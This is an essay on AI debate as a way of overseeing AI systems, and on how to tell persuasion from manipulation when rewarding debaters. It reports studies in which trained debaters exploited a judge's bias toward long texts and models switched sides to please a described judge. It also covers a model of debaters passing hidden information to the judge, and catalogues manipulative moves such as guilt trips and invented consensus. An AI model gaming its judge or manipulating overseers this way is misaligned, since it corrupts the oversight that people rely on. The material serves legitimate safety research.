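# Endorsement of how one's mind was changed as a test separating persuasion from manipulation in AI debate

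## AI debate and the trouble with rewarding whoever changes the judge's mind

AI debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who is usually a person and sometimes a weaker AI model, and training rewards the debater that convinces the judge. Researchers developed the method for questions that the judge could not answer well alone. In most of their experiments, somebody already knew the right answer, so the researchers could check whether the judge ended up believing it. This check isn't possible for contested moral questions. A debater earns the same reward whether it changes the judge's mind with good reasons or with a trick. One possible remedy is to reward a debater only for changes of mind that the judge still approves of after learning how the debater produced them.

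### The 2018 proposal

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which behaviour they prefer, which works as long as people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. Once supervisors can no longer evaluate a system's plans or proofs, their ratings carry little information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second, equally capable system with an incentive to look for flaws in the first one's work.

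In the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objections and ends when one debater can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about Alaska and Bali, because a strong opponent would have raised whatever mattered most.

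Irving and colleagues state outright the assumption behind all of this, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep every later answer consistent with the lie, while the opponent only has to follow it to a claim the judge can check. In their example of counting prime numbers, Alice overstates how many primes there are below a million, and Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her false total, so at least one of them is also false, and Bob picks that half and asks again. After about twenty halvings they are arguing over a single number, and a judge who could never have counted the primes can still test whether that number is prime.

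If the assumption holds, training should push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since neither could do better by lying. Irving and colleagues supported this idea with a theorem, which they offered only as an analogy. A judge limited to fairly quick computations (polynomial time) can settle the class of problems called NP by checking one proposed answer and its evidence. Given a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far larger. Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to show whether the analogy carries over to human judges. Their own experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9%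 when an honest debater and a lying one, each having named its digit in advance, took turns choosing the pixels.

### What debate does when somebody knows the answer

That last figure could be calculated only because every image came with a label. Researchers call such an independently known answer the ground truth, and the later experiments with human judges also depend on it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge claims that experts had established as true or false from journal articles. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, questioned two debaters over three rounds, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when judges instead consulted a single AI adviser assigned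 at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. When the adviser argued against judges who had started out right, only 49.3% of them were still right at the end.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) points the same way. The researchers asked 507 participants, split across five conditions, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. By design, about half began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Among those who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten wrong. A single adviser again brought no improvement. When AI models were the judges, debate improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 but sharply reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model,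 so a language model is a doubtful substitute for a human judge.

In both studies the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. Training them to win is a harsher test, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. When the model was trained without an opponent, its reward kept climbing while its solutions got worse, because it was learning what the judge would accept. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this, but only under a word limit. In early runs without a limit, the critic's texts grew longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

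The researchers could recognise a rising reward as a bad sign because they had an answer key, which they used for measurement but not in the debate training. They think methods like debate are most needed for tasks that include "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs", for which nobody has an answer key.

### Is it wrong to farm octopuses?

Suppose a judge, Ruth, has not thought much about whether it is wrong to farm octopuses. Before the debate, her credence that it is wrong (how likely she thinks the claim is to be right, from 0 to 1) is 0.40. Debate experiments already collect such numbers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reported a probability for each answer, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. After the debate, Ruth's credence is 0.70, a belief change of 0.30. If the reward tracks belief change, the debater arguing that farming octopuses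 is wrong earns 0.30 and its opponent loses 0.30.

Two different debates could both end there. In one, the debater presents the evidence that octopuses feel pain, describes how a farm would house and kill them, and argues that if Ruth objects to treating pigs this way, she needs a reason to exempt octopuses. She looks for one, fails to find it, and moves to 0.70. This is rational persuasion, which influences people by giving them reasons and evidence to assess.

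In the other debate, the debater opens with a long story about one captive octopus with a name. It remarks in passing that thoughtful people have mostly made up their minds. It leaves out the studies that point the other way and saves its most distressing image for the final statement, when the opponent can no longer reply. Ruth again moves to 0.70. Many people would call this manipulation, which can be provisionally defined as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that, on the usual view, wrongs the person influenced. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and parts of this example are debatable too, since a vivid story may help Ruth understand what confinement is like.

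The reward is 0.30 in both cases. With a factual claim, one could at least check afterwards whether Ruth had moved towards the truth, and the error rate would reveal a debater that relied on tricks regardless of the facts. A moral question may have a right answer, but there is nowhere to look it up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper calling for experiments on human judges, leaves open whether such answers exist, but points out that without a source of truth, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct one. It also warns that debate may make good judges better but reinforce the biases of poor ones. On a moral question, it would be hard to tell which was happening.

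An opponent may be able to expose some of the manipulation in the octopus debate. Irving and colleagues counted on something like this, and suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side has revealed it. If the debater invents a study, its opponent can say so and Ruth can check. But every sentence in the second debate could be true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model of debate, a debater can use that freedom to pass the judge extra information on some other matter with little risk to its chance of winning. The octopus dispute is also fundamentally about how much an animal's suffering should count against the interests of people who would eat it or make a living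 from it, and repeatedly halving the dispute can't turn that into a fact Ruth can test. An accusation of manipulation is also just another statement in the debate, which a manipulative debater can make too.

Rewarding honesty directly is also difficult. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but saw that this would invite collusion because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could agree on false statements that sound consistent. They also conceded that a reader might well accept debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph but still doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may start from mistaken moral sentiments and refuse to change them.

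### An experiment on moral questions

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 items, mostly moral dilemmas but also some opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their view of each item five times, then reworded the items and asked again. They discarded every item on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

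Next, a model read a description of the debate's supposed judge, a character written to disagree with the model's own view. The model then chose a side to defend. Each debater spoke three times, at about 200 words a turn. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner, with instructions to stay objective rather than play that character. No human judges took part, and the debaters received no training.

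The models frequently dropped their own view and took the side the character would like. They rarely switched when the researchers described no judge. When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, it won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held beforehand. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its prior view, it tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant.

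Carro and colleagues read the persuasive advantage as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which seems too generous. Across repeated debates on the same item, Haiku picked the same side about 85% of the time, largely regardless of who was arguing or how. The researchers themselves attribute this in good part to Haiku's prior beliefs. If those beliefs resemble the debaters' own, then a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's as well, and would have won more often whether or not honesty helps. The experiment can't settle this, because without ground truth the researchers could not calculate how often the judge was right or tell which wins were deserved. The results do suggest that the better arguments don't always win, though the evidence for that is one model's opinion of the arguments.

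### Paying only for changes the judge endorses

The proposal adds a stage after the debate. Ruth gave her credence as 0.40 before the debate and 0.70 after it. She now reads a disclosure of how that change came about, including which arguments and evidence moved her, what the debater left out, and why the distressing image came last. She then says whether she endorses the way her belief changed, and states her credence again. The part of the original change that remains is called its survival. The debater earns a reward only for change that Ruth still endorses, though the formula can combine her answers in more than one way. If she learns that the debater held the image back so that nobody could answer it, and she disowns the shift, the debater gets no reward for it. The reward is meant to train debaters to give up methods that stop working once the judge hears about them. No single paper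 founded the proposal, and nobody has published a training run with this reward, so the case for it has to rely on related research.

It is unclear whether endorsement marks the right line between persuasion and manipulation. Ruth might approve of a manipulative debate because she likes the conclusion she reached, or disown a sound argument because she is embarrassed that a picture helped persuade her. It is also unclear whether anyone can elicit her endorsement reliably. Ruth may not know what moved her, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines rhetorical strategies that could tilt a human judge's verdict. Whoever writes the disclosure also gets another chance to influence her.

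## What makes an influence manipulative

It would help Ruth to know what makes an influence manipulative before she says whether she approves of how a debater changed her mind, but philosophers don't agree on this. The provisional definition of manipulation, as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, is too broad. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview isn't threatening the interviewer, and the suit is poor evidence of how she will work, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

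The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) collects attempts at a better account of manipulation. Most of them concern getting someone to do something, while a debate changes what Ruth believes, so they need slight adapting. To test them, here are five hypothetical moves that could take Ruth from 0.40 to 0.70. In each, the debater is arguing that farming octopuses is wrong.

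- A sound argument: Ruth already thinks it wrong to cause animals serious pain for a small pleasure, and the debater shows her that octopus farming does this.
- A vivid description: the debater describes, accurately and in detail, what one octopus goes through between hatching and slaughter.
- A guilt trip: the debater tells Ruth that a decent person wouldn't need convincing and that she should be ashamed of hesitating.
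- A false claim of consensus: the debater tells her that nearly all moral philosophers oppose octopus farming, which it has made up.
- A one-sided choice of true facts: the debater cites only findings that help its case and keeps quiet about a strong contrary one that its opponent has overlooked.

### Getting around a person's reason

Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influence that never passes through a person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising or hypnosis to work. That definition is too narrow, because it excludes guilt trips, which give a person plenty to deliberate about, as does everything else a debater could put in writing.

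A looser version is that manipulation brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This version instead covers too much. Pictures of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet may frighten a smoker without telling him anything new, but many people would not call them manipulative.

Other philosophers concentrate on whether the person can see the influence. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) sets out four conditions that the political theorist Alan Ware proposed in 1981 for A to have manipulated B. First, A changes B's values or choices, or the reasons behind them. Second, A does this by restricting or structuring B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information. Third, B doesn't know or understand how A is affecting the choice. Fourth, a moral agent in A's position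 would normally be responsible for the results. Alan Strudler defines manipulation as changing behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits the false consensus and the missing study well, but it doesn't fit nagging. A child who asks for ice cream forty times hides nothing, and the parent who gives in knows exactly why. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator must at least hide his aim, but the child doesn't hide that either. Noggle gives a political example, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, which showed a small girl counting petals just before a nuclear explosion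 and hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a war. It was obviously meant to frighten people into voting against him, yet it remains a standard example of manipulation.

### A politician who gives good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, makes a different argument against the bypassing account. He opposes the view that manipulation must either bypass or subvert people's rational capacities, which he takes to be the abilities they use to revise their beliefs logically, weigh options against their values, adjust to new information and act on the result.

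He begins with Jones, a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. Jones depends on his voters' reasoning rather than bypassing it, because he needs them to infer that he is like them and that they therefore have a reason to vote for him. A defender of the bypassing account can answer that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning by giving them a false premise.

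Gorin gives an example that doesn't depend on falsehood. Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win by campaigning mainly on that, so she asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the most popular positions on everything else and argues for them persuasively. These positions are also the right ones, so her voters follow good arguments to correct conclusions. They elect her, and she starts on the climate policies that most of them oppose. Gorin thinks she has manipulated them, although their reasoning worked as it should throughout.

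One could object that Green's case feels manipulative because she hid her campaign's purpose from her voters. Gorin has a second case that involves less concealment. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends that time earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, though everything he told you was true. He too had a hidden purpose, so someone who thinks covert intent makes an influence manipulative can claim both cases. But both are strong evidence against the idea that manipulation must spoil the listener's reasoning. The fault can lie in why the speaker chose those reasons, and the listener won't find it by checking her own thinking.

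This matters for AI debate because a debater rewarded for changing beliefs is in Green's position on every question. When a good argument would change Ruth's belief the most, the debater will give her one, and she may have no complaint about anything she read.

### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on what matters less to their choice. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. Anne Barnhill adds that the result typically goes against the manipulated person's interest. Noggle uses the manipulator's own ideals as the standard, so a speaker who sincerely believes a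 bad argument isn't manipulating anyone with it. Jason Hanna disagrees, because he thinks it matters whether the reason is actually bad.

Trickery includes more than lying. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need many in the next six months. He counts this as deceiving without lying, and a debater that omits a study that contradicts its case is doing much the same.

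Trickery doesn't explain manipulation through pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." She may rightly believe him and have an excellent reason to eat. Mark hasn't given her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, yet this looks like a clear case of manipulation.

In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed an account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their example is a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has neither forced nor persuaded him. Iago is a counterexample to this account. He plants Desdemona's handkerchief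 so that Othello will suspect her, which he could do without putting Othello under any pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one way of manipulating people.

Joel Rudinow roughly combined the two accounts in 1978, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The combined definition covers far more cases than either account alone, but it does not explain what deception and pressure have in common. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a common feature. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting a vulnerability or lacking transparency, and that an influence can have more or fewer of them, with no sharp line where manipulation begins.

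### Failing to track reasons, or not caring about them

Other definitions still explain manipulation in terms of reason, but without claiming that it avoids reason. Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make the person's deliberation worse. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

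Candidate Green is a problem for Hanna and Renzo, since her voters responded to good reasons and deliberated well. She seems to fit Gorin's wording better, because what she says tracks the polls. Another awkward case, from Gorin's 2014 paper, is a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make a decision that agrees with her own considered judgement. Her doctor presents the statistics in whichever way will tip her towards that decision. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, though without doing wrong, and the trick brings her closer to what she has reason to do. Renzo could answer that she still acted for the wrong reason. It also matters which reasons count, because a person's moral reasons may differ from her self-interested ones, and what she has reason to do given her beliefs may differ from what she has reason to do given the facts.

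Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons to the other person, meaning whether it helps her do, think or feel what the reasons support because she recognises them. On this account, an influencer avoids manipulation only if he meets two conditions. If his method had not revealed reasons, he would have chosen a different one, and if he had chosen a method, it would have revealed reasons. Green therefore counts as a manipulator, because she would have dropped her good arguments as soon as the polls changed. So does the nagging child, who will use whatever gets the ice cream.

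Klenk's account probably covers too much. He accepts that lovers, parents of small children and bantering friends are all manipulative in his sense, often innocently, and that whether they do anything wrong depends on the context. His position is consistent, but it uses the word much more broadly than people usually do when they complain of manipulation.

It is also unclear whether an AI debater can be careless, since it may not care about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Some people would say that the algorithm can't manipulate without intentions, while others would blame designers who took too little care over what it might learn. Klenk's conditions have a practical advantage because they concern what the influencer would have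 done in other circumstances. Researchers can test this with an AI debater, though not with a politician, by running it many times and offering it an equally effective method that reveals nothing.

A debater rewarded for belief change would presumably fail this check. One rewarded for endorsement might pass if judges reliably refused to endorse methods that hid the reasons from them, because those methods would no longer be rewarded. The debater would still be motivated by reward, though. Klenk also writes that a manipulator never aims to reveal reasons as an end in itself, and by that stricter standard the debater would be manipulative whatever it was rewarded for.

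### The five moves compared

The table applies these definitions to the octopus debate. "Yes" means the move is manipulation under that definition. The verdicts are inferences, since none of these philosophers discussed the five moves. The verdicts also assume that the debater picks each move only because it will shift Ruth's credence.

| Move | Non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Failure to track reasons | Carelessness |
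|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No | No | No | No | Depends | Yes |
| Vivid description | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Yes |
| Guilt trip | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False claim of consensus | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided true facts | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No move gets the same verdict under every account. The sound argument is the least likely to count as manipulation, and does so only if the debater's reasons for choosing it matter, as they do for Klenk and in Gorin's later definition. The false claim of consensus comes closest to counting as manipulation under every account, but two of its verdicts are uncertain because they depend on how it influences Ruth. She may treat it as evidence, in which case her reasoning is sound and only the evidence is bad, or she may simply dislike being in a minority.

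The guilt trip is trickery only if it makes Ruth feel guiltier than she should. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. So to judge whether the debater tricked Ruth into feeling guilty, people may first have to decide how wrong it is to farm octopuses, which is what the debate is about.

### Why feelings make moral argument a hard case

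The vivid description has the most uncertain verdicts of the five, probably because moral persuasion often works through feeling and imagination, and it's hard to see how it could do without them. To apply the Golden Rule, for example, people imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, point out that philosophers have long regarded some emotions as rational responses, such as a negative emotion towards an injustice. Klenk builds this into his own account, on which a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons just as an argument can. This rescues the Golden Rule, but we still need a way to tell which appeals to emotion count as rational persuasion, which the definition was supposed to provide.

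As Noggle reports it, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that an appeal to emotion is neither coercive nor manipulative if the speaker genuinely feels the emotion and the same thing produces it in both speaker and listener. A politician who fears immigration because immigrants may one day vote for his rivals, but gets voters to fear it by talking about crime, fails this test. The test may also help explain why few people would call Churchill's wartime speeches manipulative, although he designed many of them to stir emotions. Dowding's matching test for arguments is that the reasons offered must be the speaker's own reasons for believing the conclusion.

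These tests are a poor fit for AI debate. A debater assigned to argue one side may not believe its conclusion at all, and it is doubtful that it has emotions to share. This doesn't prove that it is manipulating anyone, because Dowding's conditions are meant to guarantee that an attempt at persuasion is innocent, and an attempt that fails them may still be innocent. But we can't use the debater's sincerity to tell a fair description of the octopus from an unfair one.

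Noggle's idea of an emotion that suits the situation looks more useful, because it concerns the listener. Suppose the description leaves Ruth horrified. If octopuses suffer a great deal and their suffering counts for nearly as much as a person's, her horror is about right, and the description has corrected her indifference. If their suffering counts for very little, the debater has made her overreact. Researchers would have to settle the moral question before they could tell which had happened, and building their answer into the reward would train debaters to agree with them. The accounts based on tracking reasons have the same problem, since people who disagree about octopus farming also disagree about which reasons are relevant and how much they matter.

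Asking Ruth is appealing in good part because she can judge the description by her own standards, and no researcher has to decide the moral status of the octopus.

### Openness and approval

One could ask Ruth two questions. The first, based on Strudler's definition, is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. If not, it depended on her ignorance. Survival, the part of the change that remains after disclosure, roughly measures this. When Ruth learns that the debater invented the philosophers' consensus, she loses a reason and will probably move back towards 0.40. Much the same should happen when she learns about the study it kept from her.

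Disclosing the guilt trip, by contrast, gives Ruth no new information, because she noticed at the time that the debater was trying to make her ashamed of hesitating. Jongepier and Klenk cite Barnhill's observation that people can feel guilty and act on it while fully aware that someone is manipulating them into feeling that way. So Ruth may still feel ashamed after reading the disclosure and leave her credence at 0.70. If she does, the guilt trip did as well as the sound argument, judged only by whether her new credence survived disclosure. A debater that wore her down by repeating itself could get the same result.

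Some who define manipulation as hidden influence would reply that open pressure of this kind is coercion, so their definition needn't cover it. Even if they are right about the word, the distinction doesn't help anyone designing a reward, because a debater that scores 0.30 by shaming Ruth learns to shame people under either name.

Asking the judge whether she approves of how her belief changed lets her object to an influence that worked on her. She might say that the debater moved her and that she still feels persuaded, but that this is no way to settle a question about octopuses. She can also approve of having been persuaded by a sound argument, which is manipulation on Klenk's account whenever a careless debater uses it. If she is told that the debater would have said anything to move her, she can answer that the argument is still a good one. And she can distinguish a vivid description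 that showed her something from one that merely upset her, at least if she knows which it was.

However, asking for approval has its own weakness against guilt trips. If a guilt trip works perfectly, Ruth thinks she deserved it and may well approve. A debater that makes her doubt her own judgement damages the judgement she needs in order to object. At most, asking for approval may catch open pressure that asking whether the influence survives disclosure would probably miss.

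### Endorsement as a definition and as evidence

A simple further step would be to say that influence is manipulative exactly when the person wouldn't endorse it. The political theorist James Fishkin comes close to this view. In a passage Noggle quotes, he says a message manipulates someone when it is intended to change her views in a way "she would not accept" if she thought about it under good conditions. This view also closely resembles the tests that John Christman and Bernard Williams devised for judging desires and beliefs by their history.

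Endorsement doesn't work as a definition, though, because people can endorse manipulation and reject legitimate persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman, Tonya, who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She may well be grateful and approve of both the tactic and the result. Yet it still seems that he manipulated her and that another approach would have been better. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that people have no general reason to reject manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it and may even require it. If she is right, people could knowingly endorse a lot of manipulation.

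In the other direction, Ruth might disown a perfectly sound argument out of pride, and that wouldn't turn the argument into a trick.

Fishkin could answer that neither woman is judging under good conditions. But good conditions then need to be defined, and one of them is surely that nobody is manipulating the person while she decides whether to approve. This makes the definition of manipulation circular. Klenk makes a similar complaint about attempts to save the trickery account with a rule against acting on disingenuous influence.

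The definition's most serious problem as a reward is that, when it is applied to the answers Ruth actually gives, she cannot be wrong about whether an influence was manipulative. If her approval is what makes an influence acceptable, then a debater that learns to win her approval through flattery has by definition not manipulated her, and nobody could call the result a failure of training.

It makes more sense to treat Ruth's endorsement as evidence. She knows things that no researcher does about what she values and how the debate felt to her, and disclosure supplies some of the information she lacked. Her answer can still be mistaken, and other evidence can outweigh it. Treating her endorsement as evidence also doesn't require an agreed definition of manipulation. Barnhill has argued that in much of applied ethics, whether an influence counts as manipulation matters less than which feature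 of it people object to and whether they are right to object. Cohen's cluster view also supports this approach, because if manipulation comes in degrees, a judge's partial approval may be a fair description of a partly manipulative debate.

Researchers could start checking the endorsement test with a false claim of consensus, one of the five moves, because most of the definitions count it as manipulative. They could plant such a claim in a debate, reveal afterwards that it was false, and see whether judges who were persuaded by it withdraw their endorsement. If many don't, there would be little point in asking judges whether they endorse being swayed by vivid descriptions.

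## Judging a belief by how one came to hold it

Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to work out when a desire or a belief is really someone's own. Two of their answers match the two things Ruth does after the disclosure. John Christman's test is whether a person objects to the process that changed her, which matches Ruth saying whether she endorses it. Christman was building on Harry Frankfurt, whose account left out the person's history altogether. Bernard Williams's test is whether people would keep a belief once they understood where it came from, which matches Ruth stating her credence again.

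### Desires about desires

In 1971 Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in wanting to have some desires and be rid of others. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order one. He thought free will depends most on which desire a person wants to act on. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he gives in, he isn't acting freely, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by.

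Endorsement here means approving of a desire one has now, wherever it came from. If Ruth wants octopus farming to end and also wants to be moved by that desire, she counts as endorsing it, whether she got it from a sound argument or a guilt trip.

Frankfurt's idea also fits desires better than beliefs. Ruth may like being the sort of person who worries about octopuses, but that isn't evidence that anyone should worry about them. Her endorsement is useful in a debate about what is true only if it concerns how she came to hold the belief.

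### Christman's three conditions

Christman brought personal history into the account of autonomy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He points out that outside influences explain everyone's values, and looks for a way to tell when those values still count as a person's own. Mele quotes Christman's three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a particular desire in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993).

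On Christman's account, the person must not have resisted the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. The hypothetical half applies in most cases, because people seldom watch their desires form. Ruth didn't notice that the debater was saving its most distressing image for the moment when its opponent could no longer reply, so the test is whether she would have resisted if she had noticed. This is a lower standard than approval, because a judge who would have been indifferent to the tactic also meets it.

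Ruth's lack of resistance must also not be due to factors "that inhibit self-reflection". Hypnosis and drugs are obvious examples, and a debate so long that she stops thinking might be another. Without this condition, a manipulator could pass the test by leaving people unable to object.

Finally, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ruth would fail this condition if embarrassment led her to tell herself that the image had nothing to do with her change of mind. Mele points out that Christman's wording applies the condition only to reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he also meant the person to be minimally rational in the present, which Mele considered a promising step.

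All of this concerns desires. Christman conceded in his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993), that this focus was too narrow, which makes it easier to extend the conditions to a belief such as Ruth's.

He later replaced the absence of resistance with the absence of alienation. A person is alienated from something in herself if, when she reflects on how it came about, it feels foreign to her and she wants to be rid of it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, traces this account back to Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, and considers the addition of history a crucial advance on both. The two versions can give different results for a woman whose parents made her practise the piano, who fought them over it every day and who now loves playing. Because she resisted the process, her love of the piano seems not to be autonomous under the 1991 version. It can count as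 autonomous under the later version, because she isn't alienated from it.

The later version is more lenient toward people whose upbringing turned out well, but it is riskier as a model for a reward. It gives more weight to how a person feels about the result, and a debater has just spent the debate influencing Ruth's feelings about it.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman worries that accounts like his appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Someone defining autonomy can reply that the conditions describe what a person would do if she understood her own history, even if she never does. That reply doesn't help someone designing a reward, because the reward has to use the answer Ruth actually gives.

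### Williams's critical theory test

Williams's test comes from a different tradition, the school of social thought known as critical theory, which is associated with Frankfurt. Raymond Geuss, who published a study of critical theory in 1981, defined such theories as aiming to free people by "making agents aware of hidden coercion", as quoted in the blog post *Critical theory in Frankfurt School* (2013).

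In a part of his book reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), Geuss asks what could make a whole outlook a delusion. One answer is that people have mistaken what kind of belief they hold, for instance by taking a value judgement for a statement of fact. Another is that the outlook supports an unjust arrangement, and a third is that something is wrong with how people acquired it. Geuss notes that supporting injustice may be an excellent reason to get rid of an outlook, but doesn't obviously make it a delusion. He answers that it is a delusion if people hold it only because they don't know it supports injustice, and would drop it if they found out.

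Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, asked the same sort of "if they knew" question about the origin of a belief. His notes cite Geuss on domination and on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but not for the test itself, so Geuss is probably better described as a forerunner of the test than its acknowledged source.

Williams wanted a way to criticise an unjust society without simply measuring it against liberal values. He began with a principle about power. Suppose a worse-off group accepts a story that justifies another group's advantage, and accepts it basically because of that other group's power. Then their acceptance doesn't justify anything, because coercion cannot make itself legitimate.

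But power also produces good beliefs. Most children go to school under some compulsion, and a good teacher replaces that compulsion with her own powers of persuasion. Williams called much successful education "a benign form of seduction". Habermas proposed comparing real discussions with an ideal one free of illegitimate power, but Williams doubted that anyone could say in general, before the conversation took place, which kinds of power were illegitimate.

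He therefore turned to the people who hold the belief. Would they give it up "if they were to understand properly how they came to hold" it? Much depends on what else they believe while they answer. If they rely on all their present beliefs, almost everything passes. If they rely on an outsider's beliefs, the test adds nothing to what the outsider already thought. Williams's solution is to start with what they believe and let them criticise it step by step:

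1. They believe that the way their society distributes power and advantages is basically just.
2. They realise that they believe this only because instructors from the more powerful group trained them to.
3. They see that the instructors are entitled to teach it only if it is true, because their authority comes from the same system.
4. They notice that there are good explanations of why the instructors believe and teach it, none of which require it to be true.

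At that point they no longer have any reason to accept what the instructors told them. Geography is different, because people would have no obvious reason to teach it unless it had a good chance of being true, and the lessons themselves suggest other ways of finding out. Williams thinks the same reasoning applies to moral beliefs in general. If I accept a moral claim only because of somebody's power, and my accepting it serves that person's interest, I have no reason to go on accepting it once I know this.

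Ruth can take the fourth step as soon as she learns how training works. The debater was assigned the claim that farming octopuses is wrong and would earn a reward for moving her, which explains everything it wrote whether or not the claim is true. The second step protects a sound argument, because Ruth has more than the debater's word for the conclusion. She already objected to causing animals serious pain for a small pleasure, and she can go through the argument again by herself. She has only the debater's word for the consensus of philosophers it invented. The test therefore counts most against beliefs a judge has taken on trust, which seems right when the debater would have argued the other side just as readily.

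### When approval and survival disagree

Christman's and Williams's tests can give opposite results for an unwilling pupil. The pupil resisted school every morning, so by Christman's 1991 conditions he did not accept the process. But if he reflects today on how he learned that seven eights are fifty-six, he will not give up the belief. Williams says that beliefs acquired by unwilling pupils will properly pass his test.

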